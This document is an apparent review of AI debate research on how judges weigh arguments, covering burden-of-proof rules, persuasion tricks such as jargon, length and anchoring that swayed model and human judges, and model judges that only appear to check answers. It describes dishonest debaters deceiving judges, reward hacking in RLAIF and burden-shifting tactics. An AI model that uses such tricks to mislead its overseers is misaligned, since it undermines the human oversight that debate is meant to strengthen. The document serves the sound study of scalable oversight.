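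Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol with access only to human judgments, and not to how people reach them, can't use substantially fewer judgments than theirs on the same breakdown of a claim. When every one of 99 steps must hold, ρ is 99, and picking steps at random is about as good as any method. Mathematical proofs have this form, and for them Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Neither approach helps much with the physics problems from the OpenAI debates, where the arguments were chains of informal steps that a computer can't check and that all had to be right.

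## Who has to prove what?

Some debates end with the judge still unsure, because neither debater could find the error in a long argument or because the evidence fits both answers. The judge has to give a verdict anyway, and in these cases the side with the burden of proof loses.

Courts also need a rule for cases where a fact can't be established. Under the burden-of-proof rules described in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), the court rules against the party that had to prove that fact. Each party normally has to prove its own claims, but courts can take into account how hard it is to prove that something did not happen.

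Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion, the duty to supply a convincing argument. In an example from *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), the defendant in a criminal trial may have to produce evidence of self-defense, while the prosecution has to persuade the court that the defendant did not act in self-defense. In a hidden-text debate, a judge who asks one side for a quote imposes a burden of production on that side. The burden of persuasion matters only if the judge is still undecided at the end of the debate.

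### Two answers on equal terms

In the QuALITY debates, neither side has the burden of persuasion. The judge starts out about 50% confident in each answer, and whichever answer seems more likely at the end wins. Khan and colleagues made their judges choose an answer even when they were barely more than 50% sure of it.

This balance comes from the design of the experiments. Outside them, a system's answers may be right much more than half the time, and a judge should then start above 50%. This prior, which is how likely the answer seemed before the debate, is separate from the burden of proof, which determines how sure the judge must become to accept the answer.

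Carro and colleagues gave model judges a belief about the general topic in the prompt, told them to take it into account, and allowed them to change their minds if the debate provided "sufficiently strong reasons". The debater arguing against that belief therefore has the burden of proof, which falls on the honest debater when the belief is false. The prompt does not define "sufficiently strong", so each model applies its own standard.

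### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the judge has to accept or reject a single claim. Accepting a wrong claim is a false endorsement, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. Call their costs C_FE and C_FR, and let p be the judge's credence in the claim. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FE, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

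p > C_FE / (C_FE + C_FR).

If endorsing a false claim does 3 units of harm and rejecting a true one does 1, the threshold for accepting a claim is 75% confidence that it is true. A judge who is 70% sure should reject the claim even though it is probably true, because accepting does 0.9 units of harm on average and rejecting does 0.7. At 80%, accepting does 0.6 and rejecting does 0.8, so the judge should accept. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and neither side has the burden of proof.

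How much a debater has to prove depends on the threshold and on the judge's initial belief in the claim. The last two columns below give the required strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Cost of false endorsement | Cost of false rejection | Threshold | Evidence needed from a 50% start | Evidence needed from a 20% start |
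|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | more than 1 | more than 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | more than 3 | more than 12 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.95 | more than 19 | more than 76 |

The rule works only if the judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. If accepting a false claim loses 19 points and rejecting a true one loses 1, then accepting the verdicts that judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates gave with at least 95% confidence would lose about 2.3 points on average, because only 88% of those verdicts were right. Rejecting them would lose 0.88 points on average. Below 90% confidence, the same judges tended to be right more often than they claimed.

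Khan's human judges were also too cautious. The team discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, and the resulting rise in accuracy suggests that about 77% of those verdicts were right. Requiring 75% stated confidence would therefore reject many correct answers.

### When one flaw is enough

In competitive debating, a team loses credit if it leaves any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. But for AI debate, Irving and colleagues proposed that a debater should have to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. Without this rule, both sides would have to cover every branch of the argument, and the debate could no longer follow a single line. In the prime-counting game, one false count is enough to defeat Alice's total.

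The one-flaw rule puts a heavy burden on whoever makes an argument, because every step has to hold. The attacker needs a matching burden, or they could object to one step after another until the judge gave up. Irving and colleagues show how this could work with a proof thousands of pages long. Alice, the attacker, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the first, she accepts everything before it, so she can't retreat to an earlier step when Bob defends the lemma.

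The rule suits a chain of reasoning, where the conclusion depends on every step, but not a conclusion that rests on several separate clues. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, and three independent clues are each three times as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. Together they raise the judge's confidence to 96%. If the opponent completely discredits one clue, the other two still support 90% confidence, yet the answer loses under a strict one-flaw rule.

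Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how much confidence each point deserves, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They expect some judges to find the rule unintuitive. If a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving argument after the opponent shows that the other is misleading.

In a debate between two fixed answers, the rule gives no verdict if each side finds a flaw in the other's argument. The judge of the debate about the two doctors in "Rx" faced a similar problem and accepted "Unknown" by default after rejecting "Blood, Brain".

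Debaters could avoid some of these forced choices by arguing that the question can't be settled. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can justify it, because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating who would win a board game, and Alice claims the game would last too long for a debate of 100 moves. She has to prove this by playing the game against Bob, trying to hold on while he tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her.

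### An answer that has to survive attack

In proposer-critic debate, the judge rules only on whether the proposer's answer is correct, and the critic doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. This seems to put the burden of proof on the proposer, but how much of it the proposer actually carries depends on the judge's instructions.

The judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives a detailed example of rules about what must be proved. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob critiques her solution, and Alice wins if her original final answer is correct. She may use standard undergraduate results without proof. If she cites a more advanced result "without providing a complete proof of the cited result, her solution is incorrect." The judge decides which results count as advanced.

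The researchers warn the judge in the prompt that Alice might cite results that don't exist. The judge can't look anything up, so Alice has to prove the results she cites. This protects against false endorsement, but it can cause false rejections when the cited theorem is real. It also conflicts with the rule that the final answer decides the winner. If Alice reaches the right answer by citing a real advanced theorem without proving it, she should win under that rule but lose under the proof requirement. Alice's standard prompt doesn't mention this requirement, so she can learn about it only by losing reward.

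The researchers also tell the judge to doubt the critic, Bob, because he is "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct." Bob's default prompt actually tells him to confirm a correct solution, although his reward for winning soon overrode this instruction in training. A second version of the prompt is closer to the warning. Under it, if Bob can't find a mistake, he must not suggest that the solution is correct, and should instead point the judge to the part that needs the most attention. This lets Bob cast doubt on an answer without giving any evidence against it.

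Under the final-answer rule, a real flaw in Alice's reasoning doesn't settle the debate, because a bad argument can end in a correct answer. The researchers note that a judge who finds a flaw may then have to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than confirming the flaw. The one-flaw rule would spare the judge this work but reject correct answers with faulty explanations.

The reward scheme eased the proposer's burden of proof. The judge model voted eight times on each debate, and the researchers rewarded each side in proportion to its votes. If the votes split four to four, Alice and Bob each received half the reward, so the proposer still earned something when the judge was unsure.

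### Shifting the burden

Judges can also set the burden of proof during a debate through their comments. The judge of the "Cosmic Yo-Yo" debate did this well by asking the dishonest debater for evidence that Starre's grandfather had bought her the asteroid.

A debater shifts the burden of proof by making the other side disprove a claim that nobody has supported. In the debate about the story "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the dishonest debater could have replied, "Prove that he didn't buy it." The honest debater could have done that only by quoting the whole story, since a purchase might appear anywhere in it. The burden should fall on the side that could prove its point with one quote, which here was the side claiming a purchase.

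Debaters can also shift the burden of proof by treating an opponent's silence about a claim as an admission that it is true. Irving and colleagues described a game in which this is fair. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Each can talk freely but can reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice lies about the color of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth. The inference works because Bob can see the pixel and because exposing one lie wins the game. In a debate about a story, exposing one lie doesn't always win, so silence is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

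The choice of rule matters most when one side has more to prove. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyzes debates where debaters reveal facts one at a time, including one about whether every statement on a list is true. Suppose all ten statements on the list are true, and the honest debater has room to show six. A judge who started at 50% on each statement and considers only the facts shown gives the remaining four a one-in-16 chance of all being true, so the dishonest debater can win without revealing anything. The honest debater wins if the judge also considers that a single false statement would have been decisive and the dishonest debater never showed one. This is a worst case, since all ten statements are true in only one of every 1,024 random lists like this.

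The same paper describes how a dishonest debater can stall until an impatient judge goes with their first impression. The burden of proof then falls on whichever answer looked less plausible at the start. This would do little harm in the QuALITY debates, where most judges began near 50%, but more in Carro's experiment, where about half of the lay judges started with a false belief.

### Answers that no quote can show

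Burden shifting is most dangerous for an honest debater whose answer depends on inference. A dishonest debater can ask for a quote that states the answer, knowing there isn't one, and the judge may find the request reasonable. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges partway through the experiment, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes.

The team tagged 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates "Difficult to Demonstrate via Quotes", but only 5% of those in consultancies. The debate percentages in its error table fit a total of 57 wrong verdicts, so 15 had this tag. Eight were tagged "Correct Answer is Implicit", and some verdicts may have had both tags. Several judges ruled on each question, so a few difficult questions could account for many of these errors.

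The table doesn't record whether the dishonest debater demanded a quote in these debates. An honest debater can also lose this way without burden shifting, if the judge prefers the side with the better quote.

Requiring quotes may still help overall. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debaters present only quotes, without arguments, to a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was more accurate than when it saw both quotes and arguments, because the restriction strongly favored the side with the correct answer. This comes closest to testing a burden of production, but it also prevented honest debaters from explaining their inferences. A closer test would let both sides argue but require a quote for every factual claim.

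Researchers have tested the other rules even less directly. Michael and colleagues don't report how often judges imposed burdens of proof or whether doing so improved their verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the ban on unproved advanced results applied both with and without a critic, so comparing those conditions doesn't show what the ban did. The researchers also tried allowing draws in preliminary training runs, so that an unsure judge didn't have to pick a loser, but those runs did no better than training without a critic.

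## What shortcuts do judges take?

A burden-of-proof rule works only if the judge applies it to the evidence. But judges also respond to things that aren't evidence, such as which side spoke first or how expert an argument sounds, and they sometimes accept claims they could have checked. Either habit can let a dishonest debater win without a good argument.

### Dressing up one side of a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested how far presentation can sway people, using debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website suspected most. Language models wrote both sides. Each side had three turns, in which it retold the case, accused its suspect, and answered the other side. The models could interpret the facts but not invent any. Participants read the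 debate but not the story.

For every story, the researchers produced one plain debate. They then altered one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring.** The speaker keeps returning to one fact from the opening and asks whether anything has outweighed it.
- **Fallacies.** The speaker relies on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
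- **Jargon.** The speaker puts ordinary facts into technical or legal language, so that a muddle about times becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Length.** The speaker goes on for longer and adds a further reason with its own supporting facts.

The researchers applied each alteration to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing the innocent suspect, in two versions each, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Treating both sides the same way let them separate the effect of an alteration from the effect of being right.

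The researchers recruited 400 people online and paid a 50-cent bonus for siding with the true accusation. They excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369. An alteration shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

| Alteration | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
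| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

No single alteration had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each kind. The order of the rows also means little, because the four alterations did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.956).

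Two features of the design affect how to interpret the 8.6 points. The longer arguments included an extra reason drawn from the story, so judges who found them more convincing were partly responding to evidence. The researchers also altered one side's speeches without changing the other's, so no opponent could object to a fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant. The experiment therefore measures how well judges resist these tricks without help, and an alert opponent might have reduced the effect.

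### The researchers kept only debates that had moved a model

Before showing the debates to people, the researchers showed them to six language models, from small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and no model switched away from it. They regenerated any debate that failed this test.

The 8.6 points therefore come from alterations that had already worked on at least one model, and an alteration picked at random would probably have a smaller effect. The screening also means that the models' own verdicts can't be used to measure their weakness. Across the 64 altered debates, the models sided with the true accusation 78% of the time when it had the alteration and 28% of the time when the false accusation had it, but the selection rule guaranteed a gap in that direction.

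Individual verdicts can depend heavily on wording. In the story of the stolen school trophy, five of the six models judged the plain debate correctly. One jargon-filled version of the case against an innocent wrestler led all five to the wrong verdict, while the other misled only one of them.

This selection is less of a defect for judging the risk in training, because training a debater to win also selects for whatever persuades the judge. Training can try far more variations than this experiment did, so a trained debater might find stronger tricks. The researchers didn't test that, since they told the models which tricks to use.

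### Noticing the trick

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased arguing. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side, and 11% identified the kind of alteration. Length was the easiest kind to recognize, but only about one judge in five identified it.

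The people who named the altered side were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Spotting a trick may protect a judge. But the questions came after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Either way, their accuracy was about the same, at 52% against 51%. The alterations helped the true accusation as often as the false one, so marking down the altered side prevented about as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. An honest debater who writes in jargon would be marked down in the same way.

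Confidence and experience didn't help either. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time.

The researchers suggest borrowing from the courts, where checklists have made different judges' decisions more alike. A debate judge could rate each side's evidence, logic and replies before choosing a winner. They have not tested this on debates. A checklist might help with an argument that is merely long, but a judge who can't see that an argument's reasoning is fallacious will still rate its logic highly.

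### Speaking first

Speaking order had a larger effect than any of the alterations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%. Overall, judges were right just over 51% of the time in both plain and altered debates, barely better than chance.

The first speaker may have an advantage because the judge first learns about the case from that speaker. But the researchers used only one speaking order for each story. The true side spoke first in the stories of the missing quarterback and the necklace, and second in the stories of the briefcase and the trophy. Comparing the two speaking orders therefore means comparing two stories with two others, however many people judged them.

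The averages were 63% when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but the whole gap could come from one easy story and one hard one. Given those averages, the true side must have spoken first in the easiest story, at 72%, and second in the hardest, at 29%. That leaves the other two stories at roughly 54% and 52%, almost no difference.

Thousands of readers voted on these mysteries after reading the full text, and they found the quarterback and trophy cases much easier than the other two. Each speaking order therefore had one easy story and one hard one, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains everything. However, debaters can make an easy mystery hard by leaving out the best clue.

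Speaking order also complicates the 8.6-point figure. In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker and 29% the second. When the researchers altered the second speaker's argument, its share rose to 50%. When they altered the first speaker's, its share fell to 67%. The 8.6-point figure averages this large gain for second speakers and small loss for first speakers. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the split is uncertain, but the tricks may mainly have helped the side already at a disadvantage.

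### What side-swapping can fix

One way to correct for a judge's preference about speaking order is side-swapping, or judging each debate twice with the speakers in opposite orders. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding to order. Nobody swapped the sides in the detective debates.

If the plain-debate figures of 75% and 32% reflected order alone, and two people judged each debate, one in each order, both would be right 24% of the time, both would be wrong 17% of the time, and they would disagree in the other 59% of debates. Swapping the order would reveal the bias and keep either side from benefiting from it. But when the two judges agreed, they would still be right only about six times in ten, because removing a bias doesn't make judges better at telling true from false.

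Swapping the debaters' order is also harder in some formats than in others. If both debaters write at the same time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, an experimenter can show the same speeches in the other order. But if the second speaker answers the first, the debaters have to argue the case again. A model can judge both versions without remembering the first, but a person can't.

Side-swapping doesn't stop length, jargon or fallacies from swaying judges, because a debater can use them whether it speaks first or second. Limits on speech length, like those in the QuALITY debates, partly address this, but a debater can still fill a short speech with jargon.

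### Do model judges have the same habits?

Earlier research found that model judges often favor an answer because of its position and prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists both among the known weaknesses of model judges, along with a preference for their own output. However, the six models that screened the detective debates didn't share the human preference for the first speaker. On the four plain debates, they chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so 71% of the time. Four debates are too few to measure a model's preference, but model judges and people may need different corrections.

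People and models agree more about what makes a good speech. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, the newest from early 2025, to score 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen experienced people had already scored each speech. The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. They scored more harshly than people, especially on machine-written text. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5 on average, almost two points below the human score. But the best model judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters.

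These speeches were about open questions, such as whether to ban anonymous posts, so the scores measure quality, not truth. A model that agrees closely with people may therefore still be an unreliable debate judge, since it may share their taste for a polished speech. The detective debates are consistent with this concern, because tricks that had worked on a model later swayed people. But there were no unscreened debates for comparison, so it is unclear whether the screening made the tricks more effective.

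### Taking a debater's word

The participants in the detective study couldn't check anything because they never saw the story. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge often failed to check the answer even though it had everything it needed to do so.

In these proposer-critic debates, the proposer and the critic were copies of one strong model, and the judge was a weaker one. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. Nobody told a proposer to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

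The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when giving that verdict with the share of answers deserving that verdict that received it. A judge who approved every answer would score badly even if most answers were right.

The verification rates below come from the researchers' questionnaire on judges' behavior, which Claude Opus filled in and no person checked. They are the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own work, such as tracing a program. The false endorsements are shares of all verdicts. Each pair of figures lists the proposer alone first, then full debate.

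| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Verification rate | False endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% | 13.5% → 13.5% |
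| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, any benefit was too small for this experiment to detect, meaning less than about 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The gpt-oss judge did far less checking once a critic had spoken. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the fall in checking from 67% to 53% could be sampling error, since each rate has a margin of 10 to 13 points. The fall was clearer, from 61% to 25%, in a version where the judge saw only the answer, either alone or with the critic's opening statement.

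False endorsement, or approving a wrong answer, was the most common error in debate for all five pairings and accounted for 67% to 100% of wrong verdicts. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, false endorsement does more harm than false rejection, because it teaches the model to produce similar wrong answers, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three successful pairings, the critic cut false endorsements by 7 to 10 points without increasing false rejections.

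### What checking looks like, and what only resembles it

One programming task was to build a tree from a given number of nodes so that its subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would have tried to build a tree with a total of 3. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B traced the three examples printed in the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the minimum was wrong, the same judge worked out the minimum itself, made up a test that neither debater had mentioned, and rejected the program.

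The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler case. The program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic named this input, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge made a table of test cases, and in the row for 0 it wrote that the program had a special rule and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge concluded that the critic was wrong and approved the program with 99% confidence. Working through the program by hand for that one input would have exposed the error, but the judge only produced a table that looked like a check.

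On the logic puzzles, judges mostly failed by checking the wrong thing. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. One proposer claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The Opus judge confirmed that the proposer's grid fitted this description and approved it, but never tested the description on the third example, which contradicts it. The grid was wrong in 165 cells. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic raised the possibility that the input should appear only once but didn't pursue it. The judge tested that possibility against all five examples and rejected the answer.

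In at least 89% of false endorsements on the logic puzzles, the judge accepted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against it. On the programming problems, the two judges that gained nothing from debate mostly restated a debater's claims as if they had confirmed them.

Judges made false rejections differently. They usually did plenty of work, but of the wrong kind, such as deriving a slightly mistaken rule and using it to argue against a correct answer.

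### When does a critic help?

The researchers propose that a critic helps if two conditions hold:

1. The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
2. The judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check, and not as testimony to summarize.

The first condition held in the three successful pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was better by only 0.7 points, so these two judges had little to gain from their critics.

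The best evidence for this condition comes from replacing one judge. The researchers gave the transcripts from the first pairing in the table to Qwen3.5-122B, which had also written both sides. Without a critic, it scored 0.805, while the weaker original judge scored 0.692. With a critic, both scored about 0.83. The benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors alone.

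The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In the successful pairings, judges who had seen the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic. But a judge who copied the critic's opinion without checking anything would score the same as the critic. The scores therefore can't show that checking mattered, and the case for it rests on Claude Opus's reading of the transcripts.

Copying the critic also leads judges to wrong verdicts, because critics make mistakes. They approved wrong answers in 7% to 20% of debates. They objected to correct answers in 1% to 2% of debates about the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of debates about code. A critic tracing a correct program can slip up and report a convincing bug that doesn't exist. In one debate, the critic forgot a line that updated a counter, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed this out.

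The effects of a careful judge and a critic better informed than the judge can't be separated in these five pairings, because both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The successful pairings also used the most capable models and included both logic pairings. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their data, "not a law established at scale."

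### Telling judges to check

The judges' prompt for the programming problems already included an obvious remedy, an instruction to check. Judges had to trace an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, and name an input that makes the program fail before calling it wrong.

These instructions sometimes made the judging worse. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The Qwen3.5-35B judge claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list, although the line of code just above prevents that. It cited two invented traces that contradicted each other. The researchers suspected that a judge told to find a failing input will make one up.

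Removing the instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score by 8 points without a critic and by about 1 point with one. This cut the benefit of debate for that pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the original benefit came from instructions that lowered the judge's score more when it had no critic. The gpt-oss judge's score in debate fell by 5.5 points, partly because 13% of its debate verdicts were then in a format the program couldn't read.

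The researchers suggest asking a judge to name the single check that would best decide between the proposer's account and the critic's, though they haven't tested this instruction. They also recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate. Known answers are easy to get for programs and puzzles but missing for the questions where people would most want a debate.

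## How often does the honest debater cause the loss?

Even a careful judge can check only what the debaters present. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the side with the correct answer used evidence poorly in 67% of the wrong verdicts, or about 38 of 57. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the figure was 46%. Many lost debates had other faults too, so these percentages show how often the honest side contributed to a loss, not how often it caused one.

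### Leaving out the decisive passage

Khan and colleagues checked the lost debates against the stories and often found a passage that the honest debater never quoted, even though it plainly proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Honest debaters also repeated quotes from earlier rounds instead of presenting new ones.

Sampling 16 versions of each argument didn't solve this. The model that picked the most persuasive version hadn't read the story, so it couldn't detect that all 16 had missed a better passage.

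Human debaters also leave evidence out. In the debate about "The Avenger", which the judge ended after one round, the honest debater used only about half of the 250 characters allowed for quotes. Both quotes about Robert's feelings came from the opening scene.

The honest debater also has to quote a good passage before the judge decides. In the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, the honest debater quoted the passage about the invoice only in the third speech, and a judge who had stopped after the opening statements would have got the answer wrong.

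Weak evidence did not usually make a loss certain. Khan's team collected between four and eight verdicts on each question in each format. Accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98% when they pooled the verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, so on most questions that produced a wrong verdict, other judges found the right answer. The team leaves open whether pooling mainly corrects careless judges or evens out good and bad debating.

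### Misreading the story

The judge of the "Jupiter's Joke" debate had to decide what the title meant. The correct answer was that a court sends Casey to face supposedly deadly scorpion people who turn out to be less dangerous. The dishonest debater had to argue that the scorpions were tricking Casey and planned to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom. This debater admitted there was no direct evidence of such a plan.

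The honest debater replied that the emeralds were already on Jupiter, so Casey had none to lose. In fact, they had been on Mars, and Casey was bringing them. When the opponent quoted the passage, the honest debater conceded the point, saying, "I read this too quickly."

The judge went to 50–50 and asked the honest debater to "reconcile the lie". The honest debater began its last speech by conceding the same mistake again. It quoted nothing from the story, even when it mentioned that the first scorpion Casey met wanted the deal to go ahead, which was good evidence against a trick. It also did not answer an objection from the opponent's opening statement, that a court's sentence would be the court's joke and not Jupiter's.

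The honest debater even undercut an earlier argument in the last speech. The debater had claimed that the scorpion queen was angry only because of Casey's link to Pard Hoskins, the convict who hid the emeralds, but now conceded that she might be angry because Casey came from Earth.

The judge said the supposed lie was enough to justify the verdict. Without that misreading, the honest debater might still have lost, because its final speech answered little and proved nothing.

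### Lying to defend the right answer

The honest debater in "Stalemate in Space," who argued that Perat trusted Evelyn, had less excuse for falsely blaming another woman for shooting Evelyn's father. Michael and colleagues say they never told debaters which strategies were allowed.

The lie seemed to work at first. The speech that introduced the other woman also showed that the opponent had quoted two passages out of context, and the judge's credence in the correct answer rose from 35% to 75%. The judge then asked both sides who had fired the shot. The shooting scene names nobody, so the honest debater could quote a line about "the woman" raising a weapon, but the line fitted the opponent's account equally well. The judge moved to 67% for the wrong answer, despite noticing that the opponent had never answered the point about how easily Evelyn eluded the probe, and was 99% confident in the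 wrong answer one round later.

The honest debater didn't need to lie about whether Evelyn fired. Evelyn was trying to keep her cover, which would give her a motive to fire. Admitting that she fired would have kept the debate on whether Perat believed her false memories, where the honest side had better quotes. Denying it moved the debate to whether she fired, where the dishonest side was telling the truth.

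### The norm against exposed lies

Michael and colleagues let judges decide how much a false statement should count. A norm of ruling against debaters caught in obvious lies formed even though judges weren't told to punish lies heavily.

There is a good argument for this norm. Suppose that opponents expose a false statement by the dishonest debater in 40% of debates and by the honest debater in 10%, independently of each other. If the judge has seen only one side exposed, the odds that this side is the dishonest one are 0.4 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one. If honest debaters improve until opponents expose them in only 1% of debates, the odds rise to 66 to one. This fits the team's expectation that the norm will become more useful as debaters get stronger. These percentages are invented. The coders tagged only lost debates, so their tags don't show how often judges caught each side.

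The dishonest debater can exploit the norm by searching the honest debater's speeches for any slip and calling it a lie. If the honest debater admits the slip, as happened in "Jupiter's Joke", the admission confirms the charge, whereas a denial might leave the judge unsure. A norm meant to reward truthfulness can therefore discourage honest debaters from admitting mistakes.

Michael and colleagues report that judges also sometimes voted for the wrong answer because the dishonest debater had falsely convinced them that the honest one had lied. Such accusations do not always work. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the dishonest debater accused the honest one of lying for saying that Starre had no reason to deceive anyone. The judge asked for evidence, and their confidence in the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%.

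The norm does not cover misleading statements that are literally true. In "Jupiter's Joke", the judge demanded that the honest debater explain the mistake about the emeralds, but did not ask the opponent to explain cutting short the scorpion queen's words.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in future experiments could announce in advance that they will penalize any lie or mistake as heavily as possible. Debaters would then have a strong reason to check their claims, but a single misreading would lose them the debate. A judge could instead ask how much of a debater's case still holds without the false statement. In "Jupiter's Joke", the honest side would have kept its best point, that nothing in the story showed a plot against Casey.

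### Do better debaters make fewer of these mistakes?

Michael and colleagues argue that honest debaters' mistakes should go away as debaters become more skilled. Their evidence is a 2023 comparison of human debaters with GPT-4. Judges were six percentage points less accurate when GPT-4 debated, and they rated its evidence slightly lower (2.2 against 2.5 out of 5). The difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.26 after accounting for who was judging). GPT-4 was also a poor liar, so the dishonest side's skill changed along with the honest side's.

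Khan and colleagues provided better evidence in 2024 with a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The 20 debaters were built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The ratings used the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Debaters with higher overall ratings gained a larger advantage from defending the correct answer.

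Stronger debaters also quoted longer passages, and the system could verify more of their quotes. Weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotes or repeat them.

Human judges were less accurate when they read debates between weaker models, but their accuracy did not closely follow the debaters' ratings. They were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, which were 139 rating points apart. They were clearly more accurate with the GPT-4-Turbo debater used in the main experiment, which was only 62 points above the stronger of those two. People and model judges probably differ in what persuades them.

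Even that GPT-4-Turbo debater, the strongest in the tournament, sometimes used evidence poorly when arguing the honest side. This contributed to about 8 losses in every 100 debates, compared with 7 per 100 in the human debates. The two studies used different judges, rules and coders, so this doesn't show that the model was worse than the people, but it does show that the model had plenty of room to improve.

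Training models to win debates helps judges somewhat. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to win debates against copies of itself about QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted to give better-calibrated probabilities, became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

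Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether replying to the opponent mattered. In their "double consultancy" setup, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither speaker has seen the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from reading both sides rather than from the replies, which suggests that the trained debaters were still weak at answering each other.

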